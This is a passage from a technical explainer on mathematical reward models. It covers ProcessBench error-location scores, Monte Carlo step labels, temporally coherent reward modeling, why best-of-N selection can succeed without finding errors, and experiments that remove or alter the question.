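Zhang and colleagues credit the model with "considerable capability in identifying step errors" and suggest using its score as a reward alongside rule-based checks of the final answer. The model's average of 38.9 beats seven of the nine earlier process reward models in their comparison, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B at 31.5 and Skywork-PRM-1.5B at 36.4.

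The seven models that Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B beats are a weak standard. None has more than 8 billion parameters. At least six were also trained on step labels derived from final answers, most of them by labelling a step according to how often continuations from it reached the right answer. The comparison may reflect the limits of that method as much as the abilities of Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B.

### Scoring unfinished solutions

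To test a whole-solution scorer on steps, Zhang and colleagues turned each solution into several instances, one per step. They don't describe the instances further, but each presumably contains the problem and the solution up to and including that step. For the cosine solution, the first instance would contain the problem and the statement that cosine repeats every 360°. The second would add the subtraction that gives 208°, and the third would add the false identity.

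If the third text is the first to score below the cut-off, the model has found the error. But none of the three texts gives a value for n, and the model was trained on complete solutions. A solution that stopped before its answer would have counted as wrong in that data, so the model may give a sound solution a low score because it is unfinished. This could explain some of the false alarms.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, describe the same mismatch in reinforcement learning. Developers sometimes build a value model, which predicts the eventual reward of an unfinished solution, from an outcome reward model. The value model then receives incomplete responses, but the reward model was trained only on complete ones.

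The choice of cut-off is another handicap. Zhang and colleagues say only that they used ProcessBench's calculation method. If they followed it in choosing one cut-off on the GSM8K part, 43.5 is the highest F1 that any single cut-off could have produced there.

Comparing each score with the one before it might have located errors better than a single cut-off, because scores can be offset by a different amount on each problem. Suppose the scores after the first three paragraphs are 12.1, 12.0 and 10.2 on one problem and 1.1, 1.0 and −0.8 on another. No single cut-off picks out the third paragraph in both, but the score drops by 1.8 there in each. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for this rule with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, so 38.9 may understate how well its scores can locate errors.

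A shared cut-off can also fail on complete solutions. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) sampled several solutions to each GSM8K test problem and scored them with a general-purpose reward model, which they name elsewhere in the experiments as Skywork-Reward-V2. The scores of right and wrong solutions overlapped substantially, and some right solutions scored below wrong ones to the same problem.

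Pukdee and colleagues then built a test set by pairing a random right solution to each problem with the highest-scoring wrong one. They kept only pairs in which the right solution scored at least 2 points higher, so the reward model ranks every remaining pair correctly. Even so, when they pooled the scores from all the problems, the scores of right and wrong solutions overlapped heavily.

Scores therefore vary from problem to problem by more than the gap within many of the pairs, so a single cut-off would misjudge many solutions that the model had ranked correctly. The scores of right and wrong solutions overlap partly because each wrong solution was chosen as the most convincing one available. But these were finished answers to grade-school problems, and deciding whether they are right should be easier than finding the first false step in an olympiad solution.

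### Temporally coherent reward modeling

A language model processes text from left to right, so its representation of the fortieth token depends only on the first forty tokens. The final layer of a reward model can turn the representation at any token into a number. Ordinary training uses only the number at the last token and does not constrain the others.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested the scores that reward models give before the last token. The study trained standard reward models from seven networks, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 90% of a set of 80,000 general preference pairs and kept the rest for testing. The models preferred the better response in 84% to 94% of pairs when scored at the last token, but in only 48% to 60% when scored at the halfway point. Guessing would give 50%.

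Results from Nikulkov's alternative, temporally coherent reward modeling, largely rule out the explanation that half a response contains too little evidence to judge. The method uses the same network and the same pairs, but trains the score at every token to predict the score at the end. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy on full responses hardly changed, from 92.6% to 92.5%. Two models can therefore be almost equally good at ranking complete responses and differ by more than 30 points in how well they judge unfinished ones. The gain was smaller in some of the small networks, such as Qwen3 1.7B, where accuracy at the halfway point rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%.

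These figures do not apply directly to the Qwen result because Nikulkov read the score in the middle of a longer text, while Zhang and colleagues submitted each part of a solution as a separate text. Separate texts may be easier for an ordinary reward model to score.

The method adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. Write r(k) for the score after k tokens and r(end) for the score of the complete response:

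lookahead term = the sum over k of (r(k) − r(end))²

smoothness term = the sum over k of (r(k − 1) − r(k))²

The lookahead term pulls every early score towards the final one. The smoothness term pulls each score towards the next, so that the score doesn't jump at tokens with no new information. Both terms treat the later score as a fixed target and adjust only the earlier one, so the preference pairs alone train the final score. Nikulkov gave the lookahead term a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness term a weight of 0.1. Much larger weights damaged ranking. With a lookahead weight of 1.0 and no smoothness term, accuracy on full responses fell to 72.8%.

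When several responses share an opening but end with different scores, the score for the opening that minimizes squared error is the average of their final scores. Suppose solutions to the rectangle problem from the previous section end with a score of 3 if the answer is right and −3 if it is wrong. Solutions A, B, C and F begin with the correct width of 4, and their final scores average 1.5. D and E begin with the false width of 8, and their final scores average 0. A model that learned these averages would score the false width 1.5 points below the correct one, which could expose the error even though no label marks it.

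The score is still a forecast of the outcome, as Nikulkov acknowledges, not a judgement of the work so far. If E had also happened to reach the answer 24, the average after the wrong width would have been 3, higher than after the correct width.

Nikulkov illustrates the difference with a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The response reads 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34, with 10 in place of 8. The ordinary model's score fluctuates from token to token without a clear pattern. The temporally coherent model's score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow. This recovery is expected of a forecast, but it could make the mistake harder to detect from the final score alone.

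In another example, a solution wrongly goes from 2y = 2 to y = 2. The score stays level through the two correct steps before this error and falls at the error. Both examples are single, simple cases chosen for illustration.

ProcessBench is a broader test. Nikulkov's main models had learned from general preferences, so he trained a separate one from Llama 3.1 8B on mathematical solutions with labels based only on their final answers. He considered three rules for deciding whether a step was wrong, each comparing the score after the step with the score before it. One uses the difference between the scores, and the other two use the difference or ratio after applying a sigmoid to each score. He chose the rule and cut-off that worked best on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench.

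The mathematics model averaged 44.9 F1, 6 points more than Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and 33 points less than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. It is about a ninth the size of Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, and both learned only from final answers. The low score of the preference-trained Qwen model is therefore not the limit of what a model can learn from final-answer labels, though the two models also differ in their training data and in the rule for flagging a step.

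The version of the temporally coherent model trained on general preferences scored only 23.7, though it judged half-finished responses well. Learning to predict which of two assistant responses people will prefer evidently does little to teach a model to find mathematical errors. Nikulkov did not run an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on ProcessBench, so the experiment does not show how much of the 44.9 comes from the two added terms and how much from the mathematical training data.

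### Coarse labels or the comparison loss?

Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B differ in their labels, loss, and training data. A comparison that changes only the loss would help separate the effects of these differences. The nearest available comparison uses Yuan and colleagues' implicit process reward models.

An implicit process reward model has no layer that outputs a score. Instead, the score depends on how much training has changed the probability that a language model gives to a solution:

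score = β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

The reference model is normally the network as it was before this training, and β is a constant, here 0.05. Language models assign a probability to each token in turn, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Adding up the terms for one step gives that step's score. If the trained model assigns a step 20 times the probability that the reference model does, the step scores 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15.

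Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, using about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight sampled solutions each. A check of the final answer supplied the only labels. They trained one version with the objective of direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs of these scores. They trained another with a cross-entropy (CE) loss, which classifies each solution as right or wrong by itself. Nikulkov reports both on ProcessBench:

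| Model | Loss | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM-DPO | Comparison | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| ImplicitPRM-CE | Classification | 67.6 | 46.2 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 42.8 |

The averages differ by 0.4 points, and each version scores higher on two of the four parts. Replacing the comparison loss with classification didn't help here, which suggests that the loss isn't the main obstacle to finding errors. The coarse labels that both versions share are a more likely cause.

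The comparison loss did not hurt selection either. In best-of-N tests on MATH problems, the DPO version averaged 50.4% and the CE version 48.4%. Their training sets differed slightly, because DPO needs a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, while CE used all the solutions, whatever the ratio of right to wrong. When Yuan and colleagues balanced right and wrong solutions within each problem, the CE version rose to 49.0%.

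One pair of 8-billion-parameter models is limited evidence, since a difference of 0.4 points could disappear or reverse in another training run. These models also calculate their scores from a language model's probabilities, which must add up to one across all possible responses. Adding 10 to every score for a problem would multiply every probability by e²⁰⁰, which is impossible, so the scores have no free offset, even with the comparison loss. An ordinary preference-trained reward model does have a free offset, which could make it hard to use with a cut-off, and this experiment cannot show that the offset is harmless.

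Similar scores also do not prove that the labels are the limiting factor, since something else, such as network size, might limit both versions. Changing the labels while keeping the same loss would give stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by training two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to classify steps. The version trained on human step labels averaged 56.5 on ProcessBench, while the one trained on step labels estimated from final answers averaged 28.9. The two versions also trained on different solutions, but the 27.6-point gap between them is about seventy times the gap between DPO and CE.

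Yuan and colleagues added step labels to their DPO version and found no consistent improvement. But they measured only best-of-N selection, and their step labels were again estimates based on whether continuations reached the right answer. They warn against concluding that step labels are unhelpful in general.

More recent work shows that a classification loss can also produce a model whose scores mean little before the end of a solution. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained process reward models from final-answer labels by treating a solution as only as good as its worst step. At each step, the model estimates the probability that an error has occurred so far. In their first attempt, they used the highest of these estimates as the estimate for the whole solution and compared it with the final-answer label during training.

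This should have encouraged the model to locate the error, but the model soon gave useful estimates only at the last step and a trivial value everywhere else. The text up to the last step contains the whole solution, so the model could minimize the loss without judging any earlier step. The experiment used no preference pairs, so the comparison loss cannot have caused this.

Jia and colleagues propose fixing this by replacing the maximum with a weighted average in which steps with higher estimates count for more. Suppose the estimates for three steps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The maximum is 0.8, and the first two steps have no influence on it. If the "temperature" that sets the weights is 0.5, the steps count for about 17%, 17% and 67%, and the weighted average is 0.57. Every step then receives some of the training signal. Jia and colleagues report that this outperforms earlier methods based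 on final answers, both at identifying errors and in best-of-N selection.

Both the coarse label and the way training spreads it over the steps therefore matter. But the method assumes that a solution with the right final answer contains no errors. In the rectangle problem, it would train the model to give every step of solution D a low probability of error, including the wrong width and the formula for a triangle.

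## Why can a model choose well among solutions without finding their errors?

Best-of-N selection puts very few conditions on a reward model's scores. Divide the N candidates into those with the right final answer and those with a wrong one. The pick counts as correct whenever

highest score among right answers > highest score among wrong answers

It doesn't matter how the model orders the other right-answer solutions, how it orders the wrong ones, or what score it would give any single step.

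A model can meet this condition by looking only at the answers. Take the problem of counting the positive integers less than 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. There are 999 integers to consider. Of these, 499 are multiples of 2, 199 are multiples of 5 and 99 are multiples of both, so 499 + 199 − 99 = 599 are divisible by 2 or 5. That leaves 999 − 599 = 400. Suppose a solver writes eight solutions of four steps each, with the steps counted from zero:

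| Solution | First wrong step | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 400 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Step 0: puts the number of positive integers less than 1,000 at 1,000 | 400 | 0.9 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | Step 2: adds 499 and 199 without subtracting the 99 counted twice | 301 | 0.3 |
| 6 and 7 | Step 0: takes the question to be about multiples of 2 or 5 | 599 | 0.2 |
| 8 | Step 2: removes only the 99 multiples of both | 900 | 0.1 |

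This example uses a hypothetical reward model whose scores depend only on the last line of each solution. The answer should be near 400, because half of all integers are odd and four fifths of those are not multiples of 5. The model scores each solution by how close its answer is to that estimate.

Solution 2 makes the same mistake in every count. It counts 1,000 integers, 500 multiples of 2, 200 multiples of 5 and 100 multiples of both. That gives 500 + 200 − 100 = 600 integers to exclude, which again leaves 400. The errors cancel because the one extra integer, 1,000, is a multiple of 2 and is excluded anyway.

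Majority voting would return 301, which has three votes. The reward model returns 400, whichever of the first two solutions it picks. But it locates none of the seven first errors, so its F1 under ProcessBench's rules is 0. Its score can fall only at the last step, where the answer appears, and solutions 3 to 8 all go wrong before that. It also accepts solution 2, despite the error in it.

A rule that checks only final answers can score well on real data. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight language models check 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They compared the models with a rule that flags a solution exactly when its final answer differs from the known one. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed,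 was 0.888. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 0.844 without seeing the known answers. The rule never locates an error, and it misses every flawed solution with a right answer.

### How often flawed reasoning reaches the right answer

Solutions like number 2 are rare on easy problems and common on hard ones. ProcessBench's annotators read 1,700 solutions with right final answers, and Zheng and colleagues report how many contained a wrong step:

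| Part of ProcessBench | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share rose with difficulty for all twelve solvers, and no solver was much worse than the others. Zhang and colleagues found the same rise when they checked right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the solver in their main best-of-8 tests. The annotators counted a missing but necessary justification as an error, so some of these solutions are incomplete but contain no false statement.

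The pattern also appears within a single solver's work. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. It compares right-answer responses on problems the solver often solved at the start of training with those on problems it rarely solved. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning lower on the rarely solved problems, and on the problems the solver failed to learn, the quality of the reasoning stayed low during training. A reward model can only improve on majority voting where right answers are outnumbered, so selection matters most on the problems where a right answer is the weakest evidence of sound reasoning.

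DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, from early 2025, are stronger than the 2024 solvers in ProcessBench, but under strict grading they were no better at reaching right answers through sound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked the two models' solutions to 146 competition problems. The models got 117 answers right, and the reasoning was sound in 58 of those, or 49.6%. On International Mathematical Olympiad problems, none of the 13 solutions with right answers had sound reasoning. The students marked a solution as flawed if it guessed a general rule from examples, even if the rule was true.

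Solvers with similar answer accuracy can also differ in how well they reason. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded proofs, includes solutions with correct final answers whose arguments people checked by hand. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 found about equally many right answers, but the share backed by a valid proof differed significantly.

The 2026 figures for newer solvers are lower, though they come from wider subject areas and use different definitions of a flaw:

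- **College-level science, engineering and mathematics.** Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, had experts annotate responses from a range of models. In 16.98% of all responses, the answer was right but the derivation was flawed. As a share of the right answers alone, the figure would be higher. They chose their benchmark's samples for being hard to verify, so the rate among ordinary responses may differ.
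- **Hard physics questions.** GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions that Yeadon and colleagues used. Of 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained an error, or 15.6%.
- **Hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems.** Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, counted right answers that a solver reached by an improper shortcut. The share was 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.0% for Kimi K3, 21.0% for GPT-5.5, 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1.

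The physics result depends heavily on what counts as an error. Of the 24 errors, the solver repaired or abandoned eight before the conclusion. Seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to affect the answer. Only two left the answer without a valid argument. In one, a solver had to count the eigenvalues below 14 in a physical model and wrongly inferred that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

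ProcessBench's annotators could count an unsupported but plausible claim as an error, but Yeadon and colleagues did not, so the drop from 51.8% on Omni-MATH to 15.6% doesn't measure how much solvers have improved. People also find such errors hard to locate. When physicists and a separate panel of language models both named a first error, they chose the same step only 51.4% of the time, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 cases.

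The shortcut figures cover more than invalid steps. In one example, a solver had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem called for a derivation from number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer correct, and a check of the steps should find nothing wrong.

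Ren and colleagues call their percentages lower bounds because their automatic detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed, but it also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. If 10% of a solver's right answers used shortcuts, a detector with these error rates would flag about 21% of the right answers, twice the true share. The experts' sample had a high share of doubtful cases, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary solutions is probably lower. Still, the small percentages could as easily be too high as too low.

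### What a strict reward model can lose

Best-of-N evaluation grades only the final answer, so a reward model can lose points for recognising a flaw in a solution whose answer is right. If solution 1 had not been among the eight, solution 2 would be the only one with the right answer, even though three of its four steps contain false counts. Solution 3 has two correct steps before it fails to account for the double-counted integers. A model that scored every step correctly could reasonably rank solution 3 above solution 2, and the evaluation would record a failure.

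Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason why best-of-N results are a poor guide to process reward models. The risk of having no sound solution to choose depends on how many solutions reach the right answer. On Omni-MATH, 51.8% of right-answer solutions are flawed. If the flaws were independent, every right-answer solution would be flawed in 52% of problems with one such solution, 27% of problems with two, and 14% of problems with three. Flaws in solutions to the same problem tend to occur together, so the true figures for two and three are probably higher. Even when every right-answer solution is flawed, the model picks a wrong answer only if a wrong-answer solution scores higher than all of them.

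This loss is hard to see in the published results. Zhang and colleagues' smaller released model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, finds errors much better than the eight other process reward models of similar size in their final comparison, with an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench. It is also the best of the nine at selection, scoring 67.6 in best-of-8 against at most 64.9 for the others. Most of the solutions that a reward model has to reject have wrong answers, and finding their errors helps the model reject them. The gain from this evidently outweighs what the model loses on right answers reached through flawed reasoning.

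How a model turns its findings into a choice can matter more. QwQ-32B-Preview, the general reasoning model that explained the cosine error, scores 71.5 on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues had it judge every step of each candidate and chose the solution with the largest share of correct steps. This method scored 65.3 in best-of-8, below the 66.2 of majority voting. The same model scored 67.6 when it instead compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament. The share of correct steps is a crude score because all solutions in which the judge finds no fault tie at 100%, and a long solution with one fatal error still scores well.

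### Labelling steps by what happens next

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them with Monte Carlo labelling. A solver takes the problem and a solution up to a given step, and writes several continuations to a final answer. If enough continuations reach the reference answer, the step gets the label "correct".

Zhang and colleagues first applied the method to about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each. They sampled eight continuations from every step and labelled the step correct if at least one continuation succeeded. If all eight failed, they discarded the steps that followed. They also trained a model using the proportion of successful continuations as the label. Both models had an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench.

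This procedure measures how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, which is different from whether the step is valid. In solution 2 of the counting problem, a continuation that keeps using 1,000 will still arrive at 400, so the false first step gets the label "correct". A continuation of solution 3 can also succeed if the solver goes back and corrects for the integers it counted twice. A valid step can lead to a wrong answer when the rest of the problem is too hard for the solver.

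Let q be the chance that a single continuation from a step reaches the right answer. With eight independent continuations and the "at least one" rule,

P(label is "correct") = 1 − (1 − q)⁸

If the solver recovers from a false step one time in ten, the step is labelled correct 57% of the time. If it solves a hard problem from a valid step one time in twenty, the step is labelled wrong 66% of the time. Sampling more continuations would estimate q more exactly, but q would still measure the solver's chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the step is valid. A stricter threshold doesn't help either, since Zhang and colleagues found that requiring a larger proportion of successes made the trained model worse at both selecting solutions and detecting errors.

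Zheng and colleagues raise two objections to labels based on a solver's continuations. The labels depend on which solver writes the continuations, so they may not suit solutions by other models. Solvers also often reach right answers through flawed steps, which makes the labels least reliable on hard problems.

A value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will eventually succeed. When a program builds a solution one step at a time, this is the right quantity for choosing which of several partial solutions to extend. But it is a mistake to treat the estimate as a judgment of whether the latest step is correct.

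### Three sources of step labels

To compare kinds of labels, Zhang and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter process reward models, each on a different kind. Two learned from the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with judgements by the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, is the human-label model from the previous section, which learned from step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected.

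| Step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8, average | ProcessBench F1, average | F1, GSM8K part | F1, Omni-MATH part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Judged by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The three models rank in opposite orders on selection and error detection. But the error-detection differences deserve more weight, because the F1 averages span 16 points, while the best-of-8 averages for selection span only one point and are all below majority voting's 66.2.

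Over two thirds of that one-point gap between the models' averages comes from Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics problems, where the Monte Carlo model scored 41.9 and the human-label model 37.1. On OlympiadBench, the human-label model was slightly ahead, at 44.0 against 43.6. The results are good evidence that the source of the labels matters for finding errors, but weak evidence that Monte Carlo labels make a model better at choosing among solutions.

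The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. Replacing Monte Carlo labels with a language model's judgements raised the average F1 by 6.4 points and lowered the selection score by 0.6. The third row is harder to interpret because its human labels are for different solutions, all to MATH problems. Still, the human-label model did best on the two olympiad-level parts, even though it was not trained on problems from either.

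On grade-school problems, Monte Carlo labels gave the best F1 of all. A likely reason is that a capable solver almost always finishes such a problem from a valid step, so eight failures in a row are strong evidence of an error. On hard problems, failure is ordinary. The OlympiadBench results fit this explanation, because the Monte Carlo model reported an error in most of the sound solutions:

| Labels | Sound OlympiadBench solutions passed | First errors located in flawed ones |
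|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| Judged by a language model | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| Human | 87.3% | 35.7% |

A model that has learned to predict success would give a low score to a correct step in a difficult problem, producing a false alarm. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B avoid most of these false alarms. Zhang and colleagues trained both models only on solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and a language model's judgements agreed on the location of the error.

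### Errors behind a right answer

ProcessBench's 521 flawed solutions with right answers are a useful test because recognising the answer doesn't help a model find the error. Zhang and colleagues measured how often process reward models located the first error in these solutions. Eight of the eleven models averaged under 30%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd, trained on an older set of Monte Carlo labels, averaged 3.8%. The model trained on human labels reached 38.2%, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B 53.9%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B 58.1%.

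These averages give each of the four parts equal weight, although the GSM8K part has only seven cases. If every case counts equally, the best model's rate rises to about 66%, because it located only two of those seven errors. Skywork-PRM-7B located four of them, so its rate falls from 27.8% to about 17%.

The published rates also show whether a right answer makes an error harder to find. Subtracting these cases from all the flawed solutions leaves those with wrong answers, which gives approximate figures for each group:

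| Part of ProcessBench | Skywork-PRM-7B, wrong answer | Skywork-PRM-7B, right answer | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, wrong answer | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47% | 27% | 74% | 77% |
| OlympiadBench | 19% | 14% | 70% | 63% |
| Omni-MATH | 14% | 13% | 65% | 64% |

On MATH, Skywork-PRM-7B locates nearly half the errors that lead to a wrong answer but only about a quarter of those that don't. On Omni-MATH, it finds few errors of either kind. The Qwen model finds both kinds at similar rates, except on OlympiadBench. One kind may be easier to spot than the other, so the comparison is only suggestive.

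Language models that write out an assessment show a similar weakness. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in correct solutions but kept the right answers. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential one, deleted a premise from the problem or had a model write a circular argument. A grader passed if it gave the damaged solution less than full marks. OpenAI's o1 did so for 25.2% of the damaged solutions, GPT-5 for 51.6% and Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, for 83.4%. All nine could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. People who graded solutions to a set of the easier problems judged 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly. Process reward models failed in much the same way as the language models.

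A shuffled or shortened solution may contain no false statements, so this is partly a test of how strictly a grader applies the marking rules. A second experiment tests the role of the answer more directly. The researchers took damaged solutions that four openly available models had accepted as valid, and added one to the final answer without changing the reasoning. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed to "invalid", depending on the model. Rejecting a solution with a wrong answer is sensible, but the models had accepted the same flawed reasoning before the answer changed.

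Giving a checker the right answer doesn't ensure that it finds reasoning errors. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the correct answer, the share of solutions with wrong answers that the models flagged rose by an average of 30 percentage points. For the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share fell by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3. The prompt had explicitly warned that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

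### Step scores that depend on the answer

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, but its choices may depend mostly on the score of the last step. To rank whole solutions, developers usually multiply the step scores or take the lowest, and either way the lowest score has the most influence. Zhang and colleagues checked which step scored lowest in eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, it was the final step, which normally states the answer, in over 40% of solutions. If every step were equally likely to score lowest, the final step would do so 11% to 20% of the time in solutions of five to nine steps. The proportion was much lower for the two released Qwen reward models.

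Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome, and attribute this to developing process reward models to do well in best-of-N tests. The training labels alone could produce the same pattern. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B learned from Monte Carlo labels, and the two EurusPRM models use Yuan and colleagues' implicit method, which starts from labels on whole solutions. A model that predicts success should give its lowest score at the end of a failed solution, where the wrong answer is visible and recovery is no longer possible.

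The best way to combine step scores depends on how the training labels were made. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score alone selected solutions better than the product or minimum of the step scores when models were trained on Monte Carlo labels. The product and minimum worked better when the labels came from humans or a model judge.

The right way to combine step scores depends on what they estimate. Take a three-step solution in which each step scores 0.5. If the scores are separate probabilities that each step is valid, the chance that the whole solution is valid is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If each score instead forecasts whether the solution will end in the right answer, all three estimate the same event, and the last one, 0.5, is the best estimate. A model that forecasts the final answer selects better when only its last score is used, but it then works as an outcome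 reward model, and its scores for the earlier steps don't affect the choice.

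## What does the score respond to, if not the validity of each step?

Researchers can test what a score responds to by changing part of the input and checking whether the score changes. If a score tracked validity, harmless rewording would not change it and a false step would lower it. Three groups have run such experiments on reward models for mathematics. One removed or replaced the question, another removed the words and kept the equations, and the third edited solutions in ways that did or didn't break their logic.

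### Removing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested two process reward models from the Skywork-o1-Open-PRM series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two models built on Llama 3.1 8B, an outcome reward model and a process reward model. For the process reward models, they used the score of the last step as the score of the whole solution. They changed the input in six ways:

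- **Question removed:** the reward model receives only the solution.
- **Question shuffled:** the solution appears under the question from a different problem.
- **Numbers altered:** random numbers replace those in the question, while the solution stays the same.
- **First half cut:** only the later steps of the solution remain.
- **Second half cut:** only the earlier steps remain.
- **All steps cut:** only the box with the final answer remains.

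With the smaller Skywork model, removing the question generally changed the scores least, and removing all the steps changed them most. Altering the numbers had a larger effect than shuffling the questions, especially on GSM8K. The Skywork model evidently responds to the working too, unlike the imaginary reward model in the counting problem, which scored only the last line and would have given a bare answer the same score as the full solution. However, an answer box with no working is also an unfamiliar input, which could itself affect the score.

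The researchers then used most of the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. The table gives average accuracy over MATH500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH), GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions for the Skywork models, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model wrote them for the Llama reward models.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | Skywork 7B, N = 16 | Llama outcome model, N = 8 | Llama process model, N = 8 |
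|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (solver alone) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half cut | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half cut | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question shuffled | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

For Skywork 7B, the last two averages follow from its scores on the four benchmarks. Xu and colleagues print 64.5 and 64.7 instead.

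They conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the problem plays a smaller part than people assume.

The Skywork results are weak evidence for this. Selection adds only 2.1 points to the solver's accuracy with the smaller model and 3.0 with the larger one, so there was little gain to lose when the question was removed. On MATH500, the smaller model chose three more right answers out of 500 without the question than with it. The Llama models are a better test because selection adds more. Without the question, the outcome model's gain falls from 10.4 points to 7.4 and the process model's from 8.2 to 6.3, so each loses roughly a quarter of its gain.

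### Missing and conflicting information

Removing the question also removes less information than it seems to, because a reader can usually infer the problem from the solution. In the rectangle example, the line (20 − 12) / 2 = 4 reveals both the perimeter and the length. If the next line were 6 × 4 = 26, a reader could see the mistake without the question.

Even a perfect checker would therefore miss only the errors that depend on the question, such as misreadings. Solutions 6 and 7 to the counting problem correctly count the integers divisible by 2 or 5, but the question asked for the integers divisible by neither. Xu and colleagues did not sort the wrong solutions by type of error, so we don't know how many of them a perfect checker would have missed.

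Shuffling differs because it gives the model conflicting information. With the wrong question, the Llama outcome model chooses correctly 24.0% of the time, slightly less often than the unaided solver's 24.8%. If the model ignored the question, its accuracy would have stayed at 35.2%.

A perfect checker would also behave this way. Every candidate is a wrong answer to the shuffled question, so the checker would score them all low and have no basis for choosing among them. Its picks would be right about as often as the solver's answers. The smaller Skywork model behaves less like a checker, because it keeps half its gain and still favours right answers to a question it wasn't shown.

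The large effect of altering the numbers doesn't indicate a fault either. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jeff walks 3 miles to work and back, five times a week. If the question changes to 8 miles and seven times a week but the solution still uses the old numbers, its score ought to fall.

Replacing the question with an unrelated one changed the scores less than altering its numbers did. This is harder to explain, because a solution to a different problem is at least as wrong as one with outdated numbers. The scores may depend more on visible mismatches between similar texts than on whether the solution answers the question.

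The experiment still shows that most of these models' ability to choose comes from the solution itself. They would probably do worst on a coherent solution to a slightly different problem, as in solutions 6 and 7. With only the first half of the solution, the Llama outcome model keeps three quarters of its gain, whereas the smaller Skywork model loses nearly all of its gain.

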